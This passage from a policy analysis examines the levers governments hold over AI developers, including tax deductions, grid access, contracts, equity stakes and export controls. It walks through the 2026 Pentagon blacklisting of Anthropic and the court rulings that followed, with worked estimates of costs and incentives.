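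So far this is mostly inference, since the share price falls of October 2026 followed company results, not official statements. But Anthropic warns prospective shareholders in its prospectus that permit problems and legal challenges, among other things, could delay power connections. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* also quotes the company's warning that opposition to data-centre construction has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions".

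A government can't target this kind of pressure precisely. A bondholder wants repayment, and may dislike an expensive security rule as much as the company does. A careless official remark could raise borrowing costs for every developer, including those with good security. If a large part of the stock market depends on AI spending, officials will hesitate to frighten investors.

### Immediate tax deductions

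Governments can change the price of a data centre more directly through tax. A US company pays 21% federal tax on its profits, and usually has to deduct the cost of a long-lived asset over several years. In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment and of research done in the United States.

The company deducts the same total either way, but it gets the savings sooner. Suppose it buys $10 billion of servers. At a 21% tax rate, the deductions will save it $2.1 billion in all. If it spreads them evenly over five years, it saves $0.42 billion at the end of each year. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have invested it or borrowed less in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the five savings are worth this much today:

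0.42/1.08 + 0.42/1.08<sup>2</sup> + 0.42/1.08<sup>3</sup> + 0.42/1.08<sup>4</sup> + 0.42/1.08<sup>5</sup> ≈ $1.68 billion

If the company deducts everything now, it gets the full $2.1 billion now. That is worth about $0.42 billion more than spreading the deductions, or 4.2% of the purchase price. This gain matches the yearly saving only by coincidence. If the company could take the first of the five yearly deductions immediately, the gain from deducting everything now would be only $0.29 billion.

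The 2025 act accounts for only part of this. Under the old rules, companies could already deduct the cost of equipment faster than in equal annual amounts, and could still deduct part of it immediately. The buildings that house the servers also generally don't qualify. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres made up the remaining 35%.

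Alphabet's operating cash flow still benefited from the change within months, as Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025) reported. Meta (2025) expected "a significant reduction" in its federal tax payments for the rest of that year and afterwards. But it had to write off $15.93 billion of future tax savings it had been counting on. Very large companies owe a minimum tax based on the profits they report to shareholders, and because of this tax Meta no longer expected to be able to use all its deductions. The write-off did not reduce Meta's cash, but it shows that one part of the tax code can limit the benefit of a generous deduction in another.

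A deduction makes building cheaper without giving the government any influence over security, because a company receives it however well or badly it protects its model weights. Congress could change that by reserving the deduction for companies that pass a security inspection. A company making a $10 billion purchase could then lose up to $420 million by failing, so it would probably accept a $300 million security programme.

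But the deduction normally goes to the company that owns the chips, while the model weights belong to the developer that rents the chips. Amazon could lose its deduction because of Anthropic's poor security, or Anthropic could ignore the penalty because Amazon would bear the loss. The two companies would have to settle this in their rental contract. In any case, a developer without taxable profits can't use a deduction straight away.

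State tax breaks may be worth more than the federal one. Texas has exempted qualifying data centres from its 6.25% sales tax, which could save the owner of a one-gigawatt site almost $1.9 billion on its $30 billion of computing hardware. The federal tax break, which lets the owner deduct the same hardware immediately, would be worth about $1.3 billion on the assumptions above.

### Loan guarantees and the backstop dispute

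With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The government needn't spend anything at first, and the borrower gets a lower interest rate because the lender takes less risk. If a guarantee lowered the rate on $10 billion of debt from 8% to 5%, the borrower would save $300 million a year, but taxpayers could owe billions if the borrower went bankrupt.

The US government already helps finance power plants on favourable terms. In November 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. The loan helps Microsoft expand its data centres, although Microsoft isn't the borrower and owes the department nothing in return.

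Similar help for data centres themselves was much more controversial. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure financing. She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let companies borrow more against the same chips. Many people took this as a request for a bailout in advance. Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that using the word had muddied her point.

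David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but he defended the idea of guarantees for chip factories in the United States. OpenAI had also written to the White House in late October, asking it to extend an existing tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment for the grid.

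The company therefore wanted public help with its costs, but it was not willing to defend a guarantee for its own debts. Lenders have little experience with chips that may be out of date in a few years, so a guarantee might have helped sound but unfamiliar projects get built. The government could also have made the guarantee conditional on better security.

The case against guaranteeing a developer's debts is stronger, at least for a government that wants leverage. If the developer failed, taxpayers would bear part of the loss, so the government would hesitate to block its sales or punish a security breach, and the developer would know this. Because the government has less leverage once it has granted the guarantee, any security conditions would have to be in the contract from the start, with a way to enforce them that didn't bankrupt the borrower. Taking shares in a developer would create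 a similar conflict.

### Federal land and permits

A data centre on private land may need no major federal permit. The developer usually needs planning approval from a city or county, a connection to the grid, and an air-quality permit for its backup generators or gas turbines. In most places, the state issues the air-quality permit. Federal agencies have more influence when a project uses federal land, disturbs protected wetlands or needs a power line across a national forest.

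The federal government can get around some of these delays by leasing out its own land. In July 2025 President Trump revoked the January order that had tied such leases to security and clean-energy conditions. He also issued his own order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. It covered, among others, projects with at least $500 million of committed capital or more than 100 megawatts of new demand, and required officials to prepare financial support such as loans, guarantees and tax incentives. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

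The earlier conditions lasted six months. Companies had little reason to redesign their security around an order that the next president could cancel, and most could build on private land anyway. A lease is more durable because its terms remain binding even if the order behind it is canceled. The federal government would have more influence over security if it wrote the requirements into each lease, but only at the leased sites.

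### Power and the Texas pause

To get electricity for a large data centre, the developer or its landlord applies to the local utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, someone has to pay for upgrades, and the data centre may have to wait for them. A regulator can therefore change a project's cost and timing by deciding who pays for upgrades and which projects connect first.

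On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most US wholesale electricity markets, ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and to help cover any electricity price increases its demand caused for other customers. IBTimes UK points out that the company was still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing data centres, so the promise may not cover much of the computing it uses today.

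Such promises are worth making because waiting for a grid connection is expensive. If a finished one-gigawatt site worth $44 billion stands idle without power, and its owner's cost of capital is 8% a year, each month of delay costs about $290 million before counting lost rent. Spending another $290 million on grid upgrades would pay for itself if it brought the connection forward by a month.

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals, although the state had long used low taxes and quick construction to attract data centres. FERC's June orders didn't go to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because most of the Texas grid is outside the commission's authority. A president who wants data centres built quickly can offer tax deductions and federal land, but those don't connect a private site in Texas to the grid.

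Texas can delay a grid connection or attach conditions to it. Under a 2025 law, its grid operator can make new users of 75 megawatts or more reduce their consumption in an emergency. A developer that wants to open on schedule has good reason to accept such a condition, even if it has $100 billion and gets no public money. It could move to another state, but it would have to find a new site, apply again and leave behind any data centre it had started building.

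Counties and cities have similar influence through planning approval. Their demands reflect their own concerns, mainly electricity bills, blackouts, water and noise. A planning board or a grid operator could in principle ask how a tenant protects its model weights, but neither has the expertise to judge the answer, and a theft of the weights wouldn't interrupt the electricity supply.

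## Government money: research grants, purchases and ownership stakes

A national government can gain some influence over AI developers by funding research, buying AI services or taking shares in a company. That influence often does not extend to how a developer protects its model weights.

### Research budgets

For fiscal 2026, President Trump asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research, according to the National Science and Technology Council. That was about 1.5% of his total request for research and development, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $181.4 billion.

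The most detailed figures cover only programmes whose main subject is AI:

| Agency | Fiscal 2024, actual ($ million) | Fiscal 2025, estimated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 682 | 754 |
| National Science Foundation | 550 | 549 |
| Energy Department, excluding nuclear weapons | 292 | 401 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 60 | 80 |
| National Institutes of Health | 290 | 289 |
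| All others | 363 | 284 |
| Total | 2,237 | 2,357 |

The Defense Department accounts for 32% of the 2025 total, or 35% including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Civilian agencies pay for the rest.

The president's 2026 request for these programmes was about $1.8 billion, 22% below the 2025 estimate. The deepest of the large cuts he proposed was to the National Science Foundation, whose budget for all computing research would fall from $1.96 billion to $836 million. DARPA's would rise by 8%. But Congress often departs from such requests. The previous administration requested $187 million for the Energy Department's main AI programmes in fiscal 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, and the department received more than twice as much.

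An agency that awards a research grant chooses the subject and can require the scientist to publish the results or keep them secret. A developer that never applies for a grant avoids these conditions, and frontier AI developers have little reason to apply at their scale.

Research can still affect developers indirectly. The federal programme includes work on AI security and on evaluating AI systems, and the results could make good security cheaper or sham security easier to spot. In the opening section's example, an honest security programme cost $300 million. If a developer ran a sham programme instead, inspectors had a one in five chance of noticing, and there was then a one in ten chance that the government would block $10 billion of sales. The developer therefore faced a 2% chance of losing the sales, an expected loss of $200 million, so it did better by cheating. If better tests let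 inspectors notice a sham half the time, the chance of losing the sales would rise to 5% and the expected loss to $500 million, so the honest programme would be cheaper. The government would have gained leverage by paying for the tests, without giving the developer anything.

### The Genesis Mission and public computing

In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The money goes towards linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, training models on that data, and automating some experiments. AI companies take part as partners and suppliers, but the programme doesn't pay for their commercial models. The order provided no funding, so the programme depends on what Congress appropriates to the department.

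The government also wants more computers of its own. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the president's fiscal 2027 request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, while cutting non-defence research by 10%. The Pentagon asked for another $4.2 billion for a new programme called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the programme would get none of this money unless Congress passes a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

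At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the two requests together would pay for about 123 megawatts of commercial data centre capacity. That is too little to compete with the leading developers at training models, but it could be enough to run open-weight models for military use. With a working substitute, the Pentagon could more credibly threaten to stop buying from a developer.

### The Pentagon's contracts with developers

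In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to develop prototypes for military and administrative use. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's was due to run for about a year, until July 2026, and Anthropic's for two years.

A fair comparison sets one year of the contract against annualized revenue, which is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was about $10 billion in June 2025:

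$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%

Anthropic's ceiling works out at $100 million a year. Its revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 corresponds to $2.32 billion a year:

$100 million ÷ $2.32 billion ≈ 4.3%

Even this overstates the contract's importance to Anthropic, because the company was growing so fast. A year later it had annualized revenue of $46 billion, and the same $100 million would have been 0.2% of that. The contract was trivial for Google from the start, since Alphabet now takes in $200 million from advertising every five or six hours.

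These percentages are also upper limits, because the government can spend far less than an agreement's ceiling. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

Across the federal government, the potential value of AI contracts far exceeds the money agencies have committed. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal AI contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, but agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, about 8%. Defense Department contracts accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. The researchers looked for contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions, so the count will have missed some AI purchases and included some contracts in which AI plays a small part.

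### Why a small customer can still matter

A developer that works with classified information needs staff with security clearances and computer systems that the government has approved. These clearances and approvals take a long time to get, but once a developer has them, it can also sell to other defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. A developer that loses them therefore loses more than one contract, and it can't quickly win the business back.

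The Pentagon's choice of supplier also influences other buyers. A bank may reason that a model the military trusts is probably secure enough for a bank, and it may copy the government's requirements instead of writing its own. If customers who provide 1% of Anthropic's revenue left because it lost its Pentagon contract, the company would lose about $460 million a year at its mid-2026 rate, more than twice the contract's ceiling. Anthropic also lost work at other federal agencies because of its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, as Denford and colleagues note.

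Officials can use this influence for security only if they know what to ask for. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed purchasing officials at four agencies. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the officials said they lacked technical experts and had trouble defining requirements, testing AI systems and estimating their cost. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, did better with a service called USAi. The agency tested several AI products for reliability before signing multi-year contracts, and wrote clear terms on who owned the data.

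Even a well-written government contract may protect only the copy of a model that the government uses. A developer can install that copy on a classified network with strict security while serving ordinary customers from another copy elsewhere. If both copies use the same weights, a thief will target the less secure one, which the requirements for the classified copy don't cover. A customer paying $100 million a year may find it hard to insist on the same protection for a $46 billion-a-year business.

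### The Intel stake

The US government's best-known shareholding in the AI supply chain is in Intel, which designs and makes chips. In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue the government up to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion.

The government had already promised Intel most of this money without asking for shares in return. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with secure chips. Intel put the shares for the Secure Enclave money in escrow, and the government receives them as it makes the payments.

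The government got valuable shares for its grants but gave up some control over how Intel used the money. As far as the law allowed, the deal ended Intel's obligations under the grant agreement, except those for Secure Enclave. Intel also announced that the government would drop its rights to recover an earlier $2.2 billion in grants or share in the resulting profits. Before the deal, officials could withhold money if Intel fell short of its promises, which they can't do as shareholders who have already paid.

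The shares don't make up for this loss of control. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote as Intel's board recommends except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement itself. The shares are ordinary shares with voting rights, although, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as non-voting.

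One term does give the government influence over whether Intel keeps control of its foundry business, which makes its chips. The government wants Intel to keep control. If Intel's share of the foundry falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. By late October 2026, the government's existing stake was worth roughly $41 billion, or about $95 a share if that figure covers all 433.3 million shares. At that price, the government would profit by about $18 billion on the extra shares, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

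In the inequality C ≤ B + pL, L is large here, and p is close to one because the trigger is easy to check and the government can act on it without proving harm. The trigger works because it is narrow. A clause that let the government buy cheap shares if a developer had "poor security" would lead to years of argument about what counted as poor.

### Forty-three deals and a golden share

Intel was an early example of a deal giving the government shares or rights to buy them. By late October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 such deals, worth around $30 billion in total, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. They include 14 in semiconductors, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing. One of the quantum deals is a $1 billion commitment to IBM. The article mentions no deal with a frontier AI developer.

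The older American precedents were rescues. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, and planned to sell them once the companies had recovered. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* contrasts these with the stakes in Intel and the mining company MP Materials, which officials present as lasting strategic holdings. Rescues gave the government more leverage. In 2009 it could insist that General Motors replace its chief executive because the company would otherwise have run out of money. The government would not have that leverage over Anthropic, which has $131 billion in hand.

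A government can also get control without paying. The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed the U.S. government's approval to buy U.S. Steel, so the two companies gave the government a "golden share" in return. According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), this share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other business decisions. The government therefore has more say over U.S. Steel, in which it invested nothing, than over Intel, in which it is a leading shareholder.

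### A public stake in every leading developer

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing public stakes in the big AI companies. The idea came at least partly from OpenAI. White House officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman for more than a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) summarises further details that the Financial Times reported on 2 July. OpenAI and other leading American developers would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth $42.6 billion. Deutscher puts the equivalent for Anthropic at $48.25 billion.

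Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake a few days before Trump spoke. At the same valuations, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $909 billion. A 5% holder has little influence on its own, but a government with half the ordinary voting shares could block any decision that needs a majority, and would probably control the company if the other shares were widely spread.

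The 5% plan seems to have remained a proposal. According to the July reports, the conversations were at an early stage and Congress might have to pass a law. The reports didn't make clear whether the other developers agreed. The Wall Street Journal's October survey of government deals doesn't include one with OpenAI.

Each household would receive a modest sum. Suppose the fund held 5% of each company, worth about $91 billion in total, and paid out 4% of its value each year. It would distribute about $3.6 billion a year, or $28 for each of roughly 130 million American households. With a 50% stake, each household would receive $280. Because neither company expects to make a profit before 2028, the fund would at first have to sell shares to pay anything.

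### Canada and the United Kingdom

Smaller countries invest in AI companies for a different reason: to have any of their own. On 29 October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced that his government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mostly to businesses and governments. Cohere is trying to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Cohere 2026). The government would supply about 23% of the new money and, if it invests the full amount at that valuation, own about 4.5% of the company. The US government has not supplied a comparable share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's funding rounds.

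As conditions of the investment, Cohere committed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030, and keep its headquarters and legal home in Canada, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Cohere will also continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and report regularly on its progress.

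Canada will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wouldn't disclose the terms but told BetaKit that jobs and revenue targets were key (*Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*). Paying in stages gives Canada leverage that the United States gave up with most of its Intel grants. For example, if Cohere moves its headquarters abroad after Canada has paid half the money, the government can keep the other C$800 million.

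Solomon also told BetaKit that the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". But with about 4.5% of the shares, Canada will get most of its control from the stages of the investment it has not yet paid and from the terms of the contract. The public conditions concern jobs, computing and location. Working with the safety institute might improve security, but none of the published commitments requires Cohere to protect its model weights to a particular standard.

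The British government runs a venture fund, Sovereign AI, that backs young companies based in Britain. On 11 November 2026 the government announced that the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank had invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* puts the funding round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion.

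The government hasn't disclosed how much public money went into that round. Sovereign AI's typical investment is £1–10 million, and even £10 million would be at most 2% of the round and buy less than 0.2% of the company. The British Business Bank may have invested more, but private investors could still have supplied nearly all the money. They include CapitalG, which belongs to Alphabet, so an American hyperscaler has a share in a company that Britain is backing partly to reduce its dependence on overseas suppliers.

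Britain may have more influence over such companies by buying from them. Its latest budget included £60 million for Sovereign AI's investments and £80 million for a scheme that buys research and development. An early order can matter a lot to a chip company with few customers, as NASA's orders did in 1962. If Fractile succeeds, the government will lose influence to larger private customers, as the Pentagon did with integrated circuits.

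The deals differ most in what a government can still withhold after signing:

| Deal | What the government gives | What it gets | What it can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion, mostly grants already promised | Up to 9.9% of the shares, with restricted votes | Secure Enclave payments |
| U.S. Steel | Approval of the sale | A golden share | Consent to plant closures and some other decisions |
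| Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion in stages | About 4.5% of the shares if it pays in full | Later stages |
| Fractile | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not public |
| OpenAI's proposal | No payment reported | 5% of each developer's shares, through a fund | Not yet known |

### Should governments own part of a developer?

Supporters of public stakes argue first that the public should share in the gains from AI, since it paid for much of the early research and may be harmed if AI replaces jobs. Those gains can be large. The government's Intel stake made around $32 billion on paper in 14 months. But stakes can also lose money. The government lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its General Motors shares, according to OPB, and its Intel stake fell from a peak of $61 billion to $41 billion.

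At a tax rate of 21%, the government already gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of a company's taxable profit. A 5% stake would entitle it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79. The main advantage of a stake is that its value rises with the share price, even while the developer pays little tax because of its heavy spending.

The second argument for a government stake is that an owner can find out what is happening inside a company. This could matter a lot for security, which officials find hard to judge from outside. But ordinary shareholders mostly receive financial information, and the Intel deal gives the government no special access. A stake would help only if the agreement let government experts inspect the security programme. Congress could require such inspections without the government owning any shares.

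However, a stake would make the government both owner and regulator, which creates the same kind of conflict as guaranteeing a developer's debts. Suppose a new security rule would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. The public fund would lose $4.3 billion with a 5% stake and $43 billion with a 50% stake. Taxes already give the government some reason to protect developers' profits, so some conflict already exists. But even a small stake would make the loss much more visible, especially if households expected a dividend.

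Government stakes could also hurt a company's competitors. Some analysts worried that companies would order chips from Intel to please the president. If the government owned shares in only one AI developer, its rivals could reasonably doubt that officials would test everyone's models equally strictly. Taking a 5% stake in every leading developer would avoid this problem, but it would give the government an interest in protecting them against newcomers and free open-weight models.

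The legal basis for these stakes is also uncertain. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could decide that all or part of its deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable". Only the Commerce Department signed the agreement, so other parts of the government haven't promised to support it. Congress could settle the question for a public AI fund by passing a law. Until it does, a developer that dislikes a condition of a government shareholding has a reason to challenge it in court.

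## Government orders to AI developers: blacklisting, compulsion and export controls on models

The US government can give orders to a developer it neither funds nor owns. Between February and June 2026, it threatened to compel Anthropic to serve the military, blacklisted the company as a military supplier, and then stopped it from offering two models to foreigners. Congress wrote the laws behind these actions with factories, saboteurs and weapons technology in mind, so it is still unclear how far they apply to AI models.

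### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of the act's powers. The act lets the president issue priority orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. The fine is trivial for an AI developer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

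Priority orders work best for standard goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could therefore argue that the government can make it deliver its existing model sooner, but can't make it train a different one or drop its regular terms. Courts have not yet tested that argument. They would also ask whether Congress had authorised the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because no law allowed it.

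The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies training the largest models to report how they tested them and how they protected the weights. The order set no minimum security standard, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Still, the power to demand information has come closer than any other in this section to addressing the theft of model weights.

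### Supply-chain-risk designation

A supply-chain-risk designation shuts a company's products out of certain government work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two versions of it against Anthropic.

Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces lets the US defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command, when an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section doesn't let him bar a company from other agencies or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with it.

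The other version comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a company that receives notice of exclusion under this act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts at once.

### Export-control law

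The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The department can do this overnight and without consulting anybody.

Courts have less room to intervene in export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

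| Power | What the government can require | What a court may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | A company fills the government's order first | Does the company already sell this, and on what terms? |
| Information demand | Records and reports | Does the demand serve a purpose that the act allows? |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Military buyers and contractors keep the company's products out of the work covered | Does the company fit the legal definition, and did officials follow the required steps? |
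| Is-informed letter | The company gets a licence before exporting the item | Is this an export, and does the law cover the item? |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The military had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon raised no security objection at the time, and gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

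In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

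Officials saw the dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who needs a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation has a real problem, even if the supplier usually says yes. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in a statement that appeared in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

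On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The second threat had some legal logic, because the limits were only contractual and the Pentagon could have used the same model without retraining. Anthropic could have answered that the limits were part of its regular terms of sale. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so neither argument was tested.

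Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. The formal letters followed on 4 March.

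### Two courts, two laws

In a four-page memo setting out the government's reasons, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Any update requires delivering a new model, which the military and its cloud providers test first. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

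Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her view that the company could have "readily dispelled" the government's misunderstanding of its technology.

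The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a threat, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cyber defence. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the 2018 act and in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

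On 25 September a panel of the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic already builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would also stop Claude from doing things the contract allowed. He considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because he read the law as applying to a company's conduct regardless of its motives.

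Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report.

These rulings only partly conflict, because the courts were applying different laws. The majority in Washington said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which Lin had accepted.

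As of November 2026, a September ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from other agencies. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest the September ruling may not last.

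If it lasts, it could affect every developer that sells to the military. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This is an advocate's reading, but frontier developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon might treat those refusals as grounds for blacklisting.

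### What the blacklisting cost, and why the threat failed

Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures, and investors were worried too. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

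This damage is hard to find in Anthropic's totals. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it also raised $65 billion in May, two months after the designation. That was 325 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Lin's injunction also blocked much of the government's action within a month, so these figures are weak evidence of what a lasting ban on business with defence contractors would have done. But the partial blacklisting evidently didn't keep investors away.

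The threat also failed to change Anthropic's mind. In the inequality C ≤ B + pL, the benefit B was a contract worth at most $100 million a year. Suppose Anthropic expected the government's measures to cost it $3 billion (L) and saw a 50% chance (p) that the government would impose them and courts would let them stand. Then pL was $1.5 billion, and the company should have agreed if the cost of agreeing (C) was below $1.6 billion.

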